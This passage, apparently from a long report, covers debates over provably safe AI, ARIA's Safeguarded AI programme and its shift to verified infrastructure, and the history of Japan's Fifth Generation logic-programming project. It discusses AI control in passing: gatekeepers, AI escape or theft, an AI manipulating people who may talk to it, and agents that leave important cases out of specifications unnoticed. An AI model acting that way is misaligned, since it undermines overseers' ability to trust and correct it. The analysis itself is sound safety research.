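$$\text{for every sequence } s:\quad \text{the machine makes } s \;\Rightarrow\; s \in L.$$

This statement concerns only the machine, so proving it requires no biology. The board judges the biology by whatever means it has. Omohundro says he and Tegmark never meant to propose automatic judgements about which DNA is safe. Their original wording gave the critics good reason to think they had, but the narrower proposal is much easier to defend.

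Requiring DNA sequences to be on an approved list would slow research. There are $4^{200}$, or about $10^{120}$, possible sequences of 200 DNA letters, so nearly every new one would be missing from the list and scientists would have to wait for approval. A list of forbidden pathogens, which Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, would interfere less but would let unknown dangers through.

Dickson has a further objection that applies even to the list. A buyer can check the proof but may not know whether it describes the actual machine, which could have a hidden circuit or a manufacturing defect. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These would make substitution harder, but the buyer would then have to trust the hardware, and Dickson expects that physical inspections would have to continue. For the list, then, the unsolved part is an engineering problem about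 secure machines, which is far better than having to predict disease.

### Closed domains and open risks

Hatfield-Dodds's most pointed complaint is that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when they defend feasibility, but argue that the work is important because society needs rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI, whose risks arise in open domains. Different people often make the two arguments, but he finds this no less frustrating.

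Dickson adds that weak guarantees will not bridge the gap. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a guarantee to be a bound on probability, and some of their defenders accuse Dickson of attacking a promise of zero risk that the paper never made. He replies that a 1% chance of producing a pathogen is not an interesting guarantee when people are trying to produce one. The arithmetic supports him. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 1%, a hundred attempts succeed at least once with probability

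$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

An attacker who can work out which attempts succeed needs only one success. A bound on the probability of failure therefore has to be very small and hold for every strategy the attacker could use.

Ammann responds by limiting the claim to contained AI systems that cannot yet discover new physics, and to well-understood tasks such as managing grids. Each application would be narrow, but a common method could produce many of them. She argues that verified software alone could make infrastructure much harder for rogue people or AI systems to attack.

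Some sceptics replied that better software security would be welcome but is not really an AI safety agenda. Others disagreed, because a developer with a well-behaved AI gains little if a hostile state steals a copy. That seems right, and secure computers make several dangers less likely, including theft and escape. But they do not stop an AI from manipulating a person who is allowed to talk to it. One critic asked Ammann how anybody would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology, and by excluding chatbots, she effectively admits that nobody can yet.

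AI progress might enlarge the set of closed domains. In 2024 Omohundro relayed forecasts that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since gone well beyond that. But Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs. He doubted that it would help decisively with modelling and specification until it was superhuman, which he thought would be too late. Ammann hopes that AI assistants will draft models for experts to audit, and faster proving does not settle whether Dickson or Ammann is right.

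More recent research agendas support the limited claim. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judges that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave, but supports further work. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) backs formal verification for substantial portions of the vulnerable components around AI, but states that verification cannot eliminate all risks. Even an advocate's essay, *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, describes the overall defence as "swiss cheese", a set of layers that each have holes. Ammann also says that the approach is no panacea. The two sides now disagree less about the facts behind this objection than about whether the name and the early publicity promised too much.

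### Competition from AI without proofs

Hatfield-Dodds expects a developer that confines its AI to tasks with proofs to lose to competitors. Conventional software will not match machine learning at what machine learning does best, he argues, so there will always be valuable work outside the verified part, and somebody will have to deal with the risks there. He also thinks that an AI restricted to answering questions is unstable, because a user can turn it into an agent with a few lines of code that repeatedly ask it for the best next action, written as commands for a robot.

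Omohundro answers that nobody has to give up machine learning, because a gatekeeper allows the network to stay opaque. In the *Provably Safe AI* discussion, he writes that a network that cannot supply a proof should not act in a dangerous setting. Another participant said this requirement would almost certainly be cripplingly uncompetitive if it applied to every potentially dangerous use.

Tegmark offers a technical reply in a November 2025 talk, also titled *Provably Safe AI*. He conjectures that as networks become more intelligent, people will be able to extract a larger share of their knowledge as verified code. If so, the penalty for insisting on proof would shrink over time. However, the successes he reports are in writing code to meet a given specification, which does not test whether a network's skill at recognising a face or negotiating a contract can be turned into readable code.

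The objection therefore stands for general-purpose AI. It is weaker where the law makes all competitors meet the same standard, as it does for aircraft, because a company cannot win business by skipping the proof. Omohundro proposes a similar remedy for the loop, which is to control the hardware so that powerful AI cannot run without constraints. He admits that this would be easier if dangerous models needed trillion-dollar data centres, and that small models that run on a phone may become capable enough to cause harm. His fallback is to secure everything else against them, which brings the argument back to infrastructure.

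### What the theorems rule out

Both sides also appeal to mathematical logic, and both sometimes claim too much. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca and colleagues argue that nobody can ensure the safety of a sufficiently general AI. If an unsafe instruction is added to the end of a harmless program, the new program is unsafe exactly when the original finishes. A checker that could decide, for every program, whether it ever does something unsafe could therefore also decide which programs finish. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it finishes.

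The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers care about particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this objection and assume that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs of its own. CSER answers that engineers could build it not to run them.

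A gatekeeper avoids the problem in the same way, since it only checks proofs and never has to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. Designers can also avoid the uncertainty by writing programs that provably finish. For example, if a search might go on forever, the program can stop it after a second and switch to a safe default.

The drawback is that a gatekeeper will reject some safe programs. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, show that this is unavoidable. They consider an AI system that certifies programs as always finishing and may answer "don't know", and they show that no such system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. A system is accurate if it is never wrong, trusted if people assume that it is accurate, and human-level if it can solve every case that a person can provably solve.

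The proof uses a program $G$ whose input is another program $P$ and a record of the AI's reasoning about $P$. If the record is genuine and ends by certifying $P$, $G$ runs $P$ on the same input and returns a different answer. Otherwise $G$ stops at once. If the AI is accurate, $G$ always finishes, because it runs only programs that finish. But if the AI ever certified $G$, someone could give $G$ its own code and the record of that certification. $G$ would then have to return an answer different from its own, which is impossible. So an accurate AI can never certify $G$, although anyone who trusts the AI can prove that $G$ finishes.

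*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a related limit by comparing how much a formal system can describe with how much information a particular case contains. More computing power does not remove this limit. Neither result makes an accepted proof less reliable or shows that a useful controller must be among the cases without proofs. $G$ is constructed specifically so that the verifier fails on it, and engineers would not need it to run a power grid.

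Omohundro overreaches in the other direction. He writes that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, any safety property that actually holds for a system has a formal proof. What the theorem states, for a set of axioms $T$ and a statement $\varphi$, is

$$T \text{ proves } \varphi \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \varphi \text{ is true in every model of } T,$$

where a model is any mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms. The system that people care about is only one such structure. A property can hold there and fail in another structure that fits the same axioms, in which case the axioms do not prove it. Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that this always happens for some statements if the axioms are consistent, include basic arithmetic and can be listed by a computer.

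For example, suppose a drug pump with unlimited memory searches for a contradiction in $T$ and delivers a fatal dose if it finds one. If $T$ is consistent, the pump is safe, because it will never deliver that dose. But $T$ cannot prove that the pump is safe, because it would then prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Real pumps have finite memory, so listing their states would settle the question in principle. But a single kilobyte of memory has $2^{8192}$ possible states, or about $10^{2466}$. A short proof may exist, but no theorem guarantees one.

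Omohundro has a better argument, from engineering experience. A competent programmer usually has reasons for believing that a program works, and a formal proof tends to be only about four to ten times as long as an informal one. If the reasons are good, writing them out formally should be manageable, especially for AI. This is persuasive for software that somebody designed and understands, but it helps little with a trained neural network, because nobody has an informal argument to formalize.

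### The bet on an unpickable lock

Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration. He thought one project listed in *Provably Safe AI*, a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked, would be an ideal test. He offered to bet that nobody would attempt it, or that the attempt would fail. Omohundro declined, explaining that he was saying such projects should happen, not that they would. Someone else accepted, writing as a co-author of the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues. This was presumably Ben Goldhaber, who wrote the post with Omohundro.

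They agreed on stakes of $10,000 from Hatfield-Dodds against $1,000 from his opponent, with these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design for a mechanical lock, if the verification does not cover picking, or if manufacturers have made fewer than three consistent copies.
- If the lock exists, his opponent wins at the end of 2027 provided that experts have made credible attempts to pick it and failed. A successful attempt wins the bet for Hatfield-Dodds.
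- The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the people trying to pick the lock must be able to study it beforehand.
- If nobody makes a credible attempt, or if it is unclear whether production took place, each side gives half its stake to charity.
- Raemon, a member of the team that runs the forum LessWrong, settles disputes, and expected to defer to a majority vote of the team.

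Commenters immediately raised problems with the definition of picking. One asked whether it would include an electronic key that senses pressure and adjusts its own teeth. Omohundro said a good design should defeat even that. In ordinary locks, the same parts read the key and test whether it is correct, so a picker can feel the result of the test. He would separate the two functions so that nothing the picker can reach reveals the right pattern. Another commenter thought finding an adequate definition was a large part of the challenge, and preferred to let the arbiter judge it afterwards.

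At these stakes, the bet was worth taking for anyone who thought they had more than a one in eleven chance of winning, or about 9%. Hatfield-Dodds's opponent later reported that his estimate had dropped below 10%. He had expected at least one relevant project to begin within six months, but none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how much AI alone might speed things up.

No lock that meets the terms appears to exist as of early December 2026, so Hatfield-Dodds is on course to win at the first deadline. His win would be weak evidence that such a lock is impossible, since there is no sign that anyone seriously tried to build one. It would be stronger evidence against the expectation that people would quickly start verifying physical objects once proofs became easier to produce.

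## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme: a new modelling language and a change of aim

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, has committed £59 million to a much broader version of the idea behind the $11,000 lock bet. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author of the proposal for guaranteed safe AI, and ends in late 2027. ARIA set out to show that powerful AI could do useful work from behind a gatekeeper. It has since dropped that goal and now builds proof tools, which it wants to use first on ordinary software.

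### The plan of 2024

Dalrymple divided the work into three parts. In the first, theorists and programmers would create a language for world models and specifications, and a platform for checking certificates. A certificate is a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check, and if it is valid, the desired property holds. ARIA (2024) first offered £3.5 million for theory. It later offered £14.2 million to three to six teams of software developers, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025).

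Another £18 million would pay for machine-learning work to adapt frontier AI for writing models, proofs and controllers. ARIA wanted a single non-profit body to do this. Because success might have worldwide consequences, ARIA (2025) also required that body to set new standards of governance and security. ARIA offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to write full proposals.

The last part covered applications, such as energy networks and clinical trials. Nine teams across the UK had joined by April 2025 (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

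Customers of the finished system would receive only answers that had passed the gatekeeper, instead of chatting with an AI. ARIA wanted guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aircraft. Dalrymple hoped that a working example would build a political consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through gatekeepers.

### Why ARIA changed course

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part, shortly before applications for the £18 million closed. Dalrymple writes in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had told colleagues he would more likely than not select none of the applicants, and the agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded Dalrymple's expectations, and he now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the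 necessary skills without ARIA's help. HASH, the start-up leading the programme's work on how people and AI interact, notes that the programme had originally treated special training for AI models as a prerequisite for using its mathematical tools.

ARIA then cancelled the next round of applications to physical systems, but let the nine existing projects run to their planned end. It explains on its programme page that the plan had relied on the hypothesis that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available, which it now regards as false. This reason has little to do with proof, because even a verified gatekeeper reduces risk very little if anyone can put the same request to an unrestricted model.

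Dalrymple became technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, took over as director. In her second thesis, from May 2026, she says the aim changed because AI had progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She now describes the goal as "societal resilience", which means making the things people depend on harder to damage even if powerful AI is widely available. The £18 million, about 30% of the whole budget, went to tooling.

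By changing its aim, ARIA concedes much of the sceptics' argument about competition, since it no longer expects developers to accept gatekeepers in time. The change is weak evidence about whether a gatekeeper would work, because ARIA changed course before it had a gatekeeper to test.

### One language for many kinds of model

A full model of a regional power grid would combine four kinds of description. A differential equation describes how the grid's frequency changes over time. A Markov process, which jumps between states with fixed probabilities, describes whether the wind farms are calm, breezy or in a storm. A Petri net, in which tokens move from place to place when certain conditions hold, tracks repair crews and spare parts. A circuit diagram describes the controller's chip. Engineers have good tools for each of these, but a blackout can involve all four at once, and a result from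 one tool usually can't be used in the others.

Ammann wants a common language in which people and AI agents can write all these kinds of model and join them together. She argues that picking any one existing language would limit too early what the tools could be used for. The new language should allow continuous and infinite sets of states, and it should handle both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, where no probability is defensible. The only restriction on the set of states is a mild one called σ-compactness, which means that a sequence of compact (roughly, closed and bounded) pieces can cover the set. The number line qualifies because the intervals from −1 to 1, −2 to 2 and so on eventually cover every point.

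The basis for this language is category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things connect. It ignores what is inside a component and keeps track of what goes in, what comes out, and how components join. If $f$ takes $A$ to $B$ and $g$ takes $B$ to $C$, then joining them gives $g \circ f$, which takes $A$ to $C$. Now let $F$ be the rule that assigns a behaviour to each diagram. The property that matters is

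$$F(g \circ f) = F(g) \circ F(f).$$

On the left, someone joins the diagrams and then works out what the whole does, while on the right, they work out what each part does and then join the results. If the two always agree, people can analyse a system one part at a time. Petri nets, circuits and many other notations are diagrams in this sense, which is why Ammann thinks one language can host them all.

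The benefit for verification is that engineers can reuse proofs. Suppose they prove that a battery keeps the voltage in a certain range whenever demand stays below 30 megawatts, and that a hospital's equipment works whenever the voltage is in that range. It follows that the equipment works whenever demand stays below 30 megawatts. If the hospital later buys a different battery, the engineers need a new proof only for the battery. Checking components separately can also mean checking far fewer states. Ten components with a thousand states each have $10^{30}$ combined states, but checking each component against its own specification covers only 10,000.

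This is harder when the parts affect each other. Suppose the controller is safe as long as the battery works properly, and the battery works properly as long as the controller is safe. These two facts don't prove that either part is safe, because both could fail together. A common remedy is to prove that each part will work properly for the next minute if the other has done so up to now. If both work properly at the start, neither can be the first to fail. In April 2026, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead one of the programme's theory projects, published a paper on using conditional guarantees of this kind to combine proofs of stability.

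A common language could make some systems harder to verify than they are today, though. A solver can calculate the probability of failure for a Markov process with finitely many states, but no algorithm can do so for every mixture of continuous motion, discrete switching and chance. Verification would become harder if the language hid the special structure of the easy cases. Ammann recognises this problem for neural networks, and wants the language to expose the arrays of numbers inside them so that algorithms can use the structure. Her precedent is Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the basis of the database language SQL.

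The language also has to express specifications. One of Ammann's examples is a limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, which could be written as

$$P(\text{blackout} \mid \text{plan}) - P(\text{blackout} \mid \text{no action}) \le \varepsilon.$$

During a storm, the grid might have a 2% chance of a blackout if the AI does nothing. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1%, the AI's plan is allowed a risk of up to 2.1%, whereas a flat limit of 0.1% might rule out every plan, including ones that would help. The limit also depends on the choice of default, because leaving the generators at their current settings could carry a very different risk from handing over to a human operator.

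### A store that demands proofs

Most proof libraries are collections of text files, which suit human authors. Ammann instead wants a database for AI agents that stores programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects, which many agents can search and change at the same time.

The database could refuse any change submitted without a proof that the required properties still hold. Suppose one agent lowers the battery's maximum charge in the world model while another rewrites the controller assuming the old maximum still applies. Ordinary version-control software, which tracks changes to text, would usually accept both edits if they were in different files. Ammann's database would reject the combination and report which constraint it violated. Every theorem in the database would then follow from the axioms, as long as the checker is sound.

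The design calls for rechecking only what a change affects, because rechecking the whole library each time would be too slow. If the library held a million theorems and 300 depended on the battery, the checker would recheck only those 300. Agents would also work on their own copies and exchange changes later, so that none has to wait for the network. The merge needs its own check because two copies can each be consistent but conflict with each other.

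Ammann also wants proofs to be checked in parallel instead of step by step through a single kernel. A long proof consists of many intermediate results, or lemmas, and a checker can verify each lemma while assuming the earlier ones are true. If there are a thousand lemmas and each takes a second, one processor needs about 17 minutes and a hundred processors need about ten seconds. Parallel checking is as reliable as sequential checking provided that every lemma passes and no lemma depends on itself in a circle. It does not speed up the checking of a single huge lemma. The checker might run on the same machines as the AI model, so that an agent finds out almost immediately whether a step works.

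A system like this has more parts that can go wrong than a small kernel. If the code that tracks dependencies missed one, the store would keep a proof that no longer held. Rechecking finished proofs with a separate, simpler program would be prudent here too. ARIA seems aware of the general danger, since its 2026 call for proposals lists the proof software among the things it wants teams to verify. ARIA's reason is that AI-driven proof search will find any flaw in that software.

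### Helping people to audit specifications

As AI writes more of the proofs, more of the remaining risk lies in the specifications and assumptions, which people have to judge. Part of the programme is about tools to help them, which would look for gaps in a specification, point out hidden assumptions, and let people move between plain text, diagrams and formal statements.

A planner for medical supplies might be given the specification that no hospital's stock of insulin ever falls to zero. An auditing tool might find a plan that satisfies this because each hospital refuses to hand out its last box. A pharmacist would see at once that the specification should have been about patients getting their insulin, but no proof checker would detect the mistake. However, the tool's usefulness depends on which cases it picks, and a reviewer facing ten thousand of them will miss some.

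Another strand brings in social scientists to study how groups that disagree about acceptable risks could settle on a specification, and how a regulator could know that a company's proof is about the machine it sells. Dickson raised the second problem in objecting to the DNA synthesiser. Ammann points to work on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, but she says existing methods need further adaptation.

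### The case for securing infrastructure first

In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann begins with how AI has changed the search for software flaws. In early 2026, Anthropic's models found one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful auditing. She thinks defenders should use the same models to find and fix bugs. But attackers gain about as much from better searching, and systems stay vulnerable until defenders install each fix, which they have to do without interrupting, say, a water-treatment plant.

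Patching also does little to protect a system until nearly all the bugs are fixed. Suppose a system has a hundred exploitable bugs and an attacker has an independent 5% chance of finding each. The chance of finding at least one is 99.4%. If the defenders fix fifty, it is still 92%.

A proof can remove a whole class of bugs at once, and software is where proofs have the best chance of covering everything that matters. ARIA's argument concerns what it calls "pure cyber", attacks that consist only of sending bits to code running on hardware. The attacker succeeds by finding an input that makes the code do something its designers did not intend. If a specification covers every permitted behaviour and a proof shows that the code stays within it, no such input exists. The proof doesn't require a model of the human body or mind, so this is the kind of closed domain in which even Hatfield-Dodds accepts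 that proofs work.

There is also some evidence that it can be done. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*, expert attackers failed to break the verified vehicle software of HACMS, an American military project whose former leader, Kathleen Fisher, was due to become ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. More recently, Anthropic's proofs about 123 libraries have shown that AI can do such work on software already in use.

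The most persuasive argument is that this kind of protection needs no treaty. A verified component in a widely used program protects thousands of organisations, whether or not any AI developer has agreed to a gatekeeper, and it works against human attackers as well as AI. Some components could be added to old systems without a redesign. Dalrymple's first idea was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly use the internet in place of dedicated wires. Other components could protect AI models from theft or keep AI agents inside their allotted machines. Software also gives quicker feedback than physical projects, which matters if AI will change society soon.

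One of ARIA's sample projects shows what a team would have to prove. WireGuard is a program that creates encrypted connections between devices. The project would verify the separate software that decides which devices may connect to what. Let $I(s)$ mean that, in state $s$, a device can find or reach a resource only if the device is approved and the access policy allows it. The team would prove that this is true in the starting state $s_0$ and that no operation can make it false:

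$$I(s_0) \quad\text{and}\quad \big(I(s) \text{ and } s \to s'\big) \Rightarrow I(s').$$

Here $s \to s'$ stands for any single operation, such as adding a device, replacing a key or withdrawing permission. It follows that $I$ is true in every state the software can reach. Even here, the team has to specify exactly when access must end, because when an administrator withdraws a stolen laptop's permission, other devices may not receive the update for a few seconds. The proof would also assume that the encryption works and that whoever issues identities does so correctly. The theorem would still hold if a thief got in by persuading an employee to approve a new device.

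ARIA's estimate of the benefits excludes such attacks, faulty settings and tampering with suppliers. It puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at £5 trillion in 2020 and the share due to pure cyber attacks at 30–40%, which would be £1.5–2 trillion a year. This is an upper limit at best, because the share appears to come from industry reports that count break-ins, which differ greatly in cost, and because not every organisation would adopt the verified software. But saving a small fraction of that sum would repay the programme many times over.

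Proofs about source code also assume that the compiler and the processor work correctly, and a processor can leak secrets through its timing. ARIA would like proofs to cover the compiled program and the hardware too. That requires a precise description of the processor, but the official descriptions are often prose documents hundreds of pages long, with ambiguities that are discovered only when two chips behave differently.

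ARIA therefore pays for attackers as well as defenders. Each defending team spends six weeks building and verifying a component. An independent red team, which can watch the work throughout, then has a week to break the component, and the defenders take another week to study the results and choose their next target. The attacks test the specification and the assumptions, which the proof cannot do. However, a hostile government would have much longer than a week.

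### Open questions and results so far

Ammann calls the programme a set of bets, two of them technical: that category theory can support the common language, and that databases, version control and proof assistants will combine into one system for AI agents. She is also unsure how quickly the work can move from software to physical systems, and whether that will justify another call for applications in 2027. Somebody will have to maintain the open-source tools after ARIA's money runs out.

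Her most surprising open question is how well-behaved the AI agents will be. The programme assumes that they can speed up verification without anyone having to trust them blindly, but she writes that how much they help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. This would be puzzling if the agents only wrote proofs, but they are also supposed to help draft world models and specifications, and the people auditing a draft might not notice that an agent had left out an important case. ARIA is therefore watching whether frontier models are likely to stay steerable until 2030.

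The theory teams have had the longest to produce results. ARIA's August 2026 list has 22 theory projects, seven closed and fifteen still active. Together, the projects are supposed to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the new languages, which ARIA still described as forthcoming. Some papers, such as the one by Capucci and Myers, address parts of the problem, but ARIA has not yet pointed to a system that engineers verified in the common language and could not have verified with older tools.

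Among the applications teams, HASH has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of what they do, and picked out the most promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test products. At least for one industry, this groundwork addresses the sceptics' complaint that nobody knows how to write the models, but HASH does not yet have an AI system running a supply chain under a guarantee.

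The security work has only just begun. ARIA had planned to spend £20 million on three to six defending teams and one red team, and it is now backing eight projects with £22 million. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Work was originally scheduled to start on 1 September 2026, so the first eight-week cycle would have ended in late October. As of late November, ARIA had reported no finished components or red-team results on its programme page.

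In its call for proposals, ARIA assumed teams of typically two to four people, with up to £200,000 for computing in each cycle. Over seven cycles, computing could take up to £1.4 million of a £2.5–3.5 million grant, so these projects will also show how much AI-written proofs cost at this scale. ARIA's funding page was still inviting teams to join in early December 2026. The work is due to finish at the end of November 2027, so teams that started in September have time for at most eight cycles, and any that join now will have fewer.

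## Logic programming and the Fifth Generation project, 1982 to 1995

ARIA's hope that one language can serve many kinds of model has a well-documented precedent in Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project. In 1982 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) and private companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo to build a new kind of computer around a single language of logic. The project ran for eleven years, cost about 54 billion yen and reached the lower part of its speed target, but there was no market for its machines.

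### A program made of facts and rules

Logic programming means stating facts and rules in logic and letting the machine derive the answers. Robinson (1983), in *Logic Programming*, starts the history of the idea in 1879, the year Gottlob Frege published the first modern system of formal logic. Alain Colmerauer in France and Robert Kowalski in Britain made it a practical way to program in the 1970s, and Prolog is the best-known result. This Prolog program describes part of an electricity network:

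```
feeds(substation, hospital).
feeds(plant, substation).
supplies(X, Z) :- feeds(X, Y), feeds(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines are facts. The third is a rule, which says that X supplies Z if X feeds some Y and that Y feeds Z. Names that start with a capital letter are variables. To find out what supplies the hospital, a user types `supplies(W, hospital)`, and Prolog proceeds as follows:

1. The query matches the left side of the rule, so Prolog replaces it with two goals, `feeds(W, Y)` and `feeds(Y, hospital)`.
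2. Prolog works through goals from left to right and tries the program's lines from top to bottom. The first fact matches the first goal, which makes W the substation and Y the hospital.
3. The other goal is now `feeds(hospital, hospital)`. Nothing in the program matches it.
4. Prolog backtracks, meaning that it undoes its last choice and tries the next fact. Now W is the plant and Y is the substation.
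5. The remaining goal is `feeds(substation, hospital)`, which the first fact matches. No goals are left, so Prolog answers that W is the plant.

The steps that succeeded form a short proof that the plant supplies the hospital. The programmer wrote no instructions for finding this proof. The same three lines can also answer the reverse question, `supplies(plant, W)`, which would need a separate function in most languages. Programmers call this style declarative because the program describes the problem and the computer works out how to solve it.

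The order of the search still matters, though. A careless rule can send Prolog round in circles forever, even when an answer exists.

### One language between the chips and the knowledge

MITI's planning committees met well over a hundred times between 1979 and 1981. They wanted computers that could reason from large stores of knowledge and expected this to require many processors working in parallel. Nobody knew how to connect the reasoning to the parallel hardware. Haridi and Sundström's *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project* describes the proposed solution as a programming language based on logic that would be the "link or glue" between them.

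The choice made sense because the hardware designers would have to make only one language fast, and everyone who wrote knowledge software would benefit. Logic also seemed well suited to parallel machines. The rule for `supplies` requires two things to be true but doesn't fix the order in which they are checked, so different processors could in principle work on different goals, or try different facts, at the same time. Kazunori Ueda, who later designed the project's main language, calls logic programming the project's "central working hypothesis" in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency* (2018).

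The planners wanted a prototype with about a thousand processors that could perform between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS). One inference is roughly one goal matched against the program, so the query about the hospital takes about four. According to Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, the best Prolog systems of the time managed 40,000 LIPS. The lower target was 2,500 times as fast, so each of the thousand processors would have to run two and a half times as fast as the best existing system, assuming that coordinating them didn't slow them down.

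Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, passes on the account of Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's leaders. The work had three stages:

| Stage | Fiscal years | Purpose | Budget (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–1984 | Basic technologies | 8 |
| Intermediate | 1985–1988 | Small and medium-sized subsystems | 22 |
| Final | 1989–1992 | Complete prototype | 25 |

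The final stage took four years instead of the planned three because MITI allowed an extra year for evaluation and improvements. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the project's total cost at 54.15 billion yen, or $416.54 million, and its workforce at around 100 young engineers.

Ueda lists the main machines in *言語をつくる* (2018), a talk whose title means "Making Languages":

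| Machine | Date | Processors | Speed (LIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI-I | December 1983 | 1 | 35,000 |
| PSI-II | December 1986 | 1 | 330,000 |
| Multi-PSI | March 1988 | 64 | 5 million |
| PIM/m | 1992 | 256 | 200 million |

The PIM/m was one of five designs for the final machine, and the largest had 512 processors. ICOT reached about half the planned number of processors but met the speed target. The comparison with 1981 slightly overstates the speed-up, because the later machines ran a new language in which, as Warren notes, one inference does slightly less than in Prolog. He still called the speed-up "quite remarkable", and the difference is too small to change the result.

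### From Prolog to a language that commits

Switching to the new language was the project's most important technical decision. ICOT had started with Prolog, but Furukawa reports that its lack of concurrency was a serious problem. A concurrent program has many activities under way at once, which send each other messages. ICOT also wanted to write its parallel machine's operating system in the logic language, and an operating system has to handle disks, keyboards and several users at the same time.

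Backtracking makes this difficult. In the hospital example, Prolog can withdraw its guess about the substation because nothing else has acted on it, but it can't withdraw a printed page or a message that another processor has already used.

A group under Furukawa began designing a replacement in April 1983. That October, ICOT invited three designers of concurrent logic languages to Tokyo: Keith Clark and Steve Gregory from London, and Ehud Shapiro from Israel. Ueda recalls that Shapiro said of the group's list of requirements, "Too many good features." The group then looked for the smallest set of constructs that would make logic programming concurrent. In December 1984 Ueda proposed Guarded Horn Clauses (GHC) and wrote a prototype in a day and a half. Early in 1985 ICOT made GHC the core of its language KL1.

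A rule in KL1 has a guard, which is a condition placed before a vertical bar:

```
send(Load, Line) :- Load =< 100 | Line = main.
send(Load, Line) :- Load >= 100 | Line = backup.
```

If the load is 80, only the first guard holds, so the program commits to the first rule and chooses the main line. If the load is exactly 100, both guards hold and the system may pick either rule. In both cases, it never goes back to try the other rule. If the load is still unknown, the goal waits until another part of the program supplies the number.

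*Introduction to KL1* (Chikayama, 1994) shows why it is useful for goals to wait for their inputs. In one example, a goal turns a 1 into a 0, and a second goal turns the result back into a 1. If the second goal starts first, it pauses until its input arrives, and the answer is the same. A variable never changes once it has a value, so no goal can act on an outdated value. Programmers assign work to processors in separate annotations, so they can change the assignment without introducing new errors into the logic, which is an advantage on a machine with hundreds of processors.

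KL1 gave up automatic search. If a programmer rewrote the two `feeds` facts as KL1 rules whose guards always hold, the system might commit to the substation and then fail because the hospital does not feed itself, even though the plant was a correct answer. To avoid this, the programmer has to write the search explicitly, for example by keeping a list of candidates and discarding those that don't work. In 1986 Ueda proposed a method for implementing search, but search was no longer built into every program.

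Warren, an expert on fast Prolog systems, considered this a mistake. In his view, a KL1 program describes a parallel algorithm, whereas a Prolog program can describe the problem. He thought KL1 was too low-level for most users but too high-level to be an efficient base for other languages. It also made programmers manage parallelism themselves, which was hardest for the complex knowledge software the project was meant to support. He would have preferred a system that found parallelism automatically. Haridi and Sundström also wanted ICOT to bring Prolog's methods back into the language.

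Clark (1992), in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, defends ICOT's choice of language. He writes that no other logic language at the time could both run efficiently on many processors and express an operating system. With hindsight, he agrees with Warren that newer languages, which combine Prolog's search with concurrency, would be a better starting point. Their agreement is more persuasive because they had opposing stakes in the question. Clark had co-invented the type of language that ICOT chose, and Warren's group had built Andorra-I, one of the newer alternatives.

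Ueda had given another reason in *Theory and Practice of Concurrent Systems* (1988). He wanted programmers to learn to think in parallel, and those who preferred not to could use higher-level languages built on top of KL1. ICOT built such languages, but this weakened the original idea of a single language for everything. In *FGCS Assessment*, the French computer scientist Gilles Kahn names five of them and says the dream of one language for all purposes is "long gone", though he considers having many languages manageable.

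KL1 worked as a common foundation. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) points out that ICOT wrote most of an operating system in KL1, about 133,000 lines, and that this refuted the belief that logic was unsuitable for software whose state keeps changing. He also argues that logic speeds up software production "by orders of magnitude". This claim is much harder to accept, because nobody wrote the same programs in a conventional language for comparison.

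### Why nobody bought the machines

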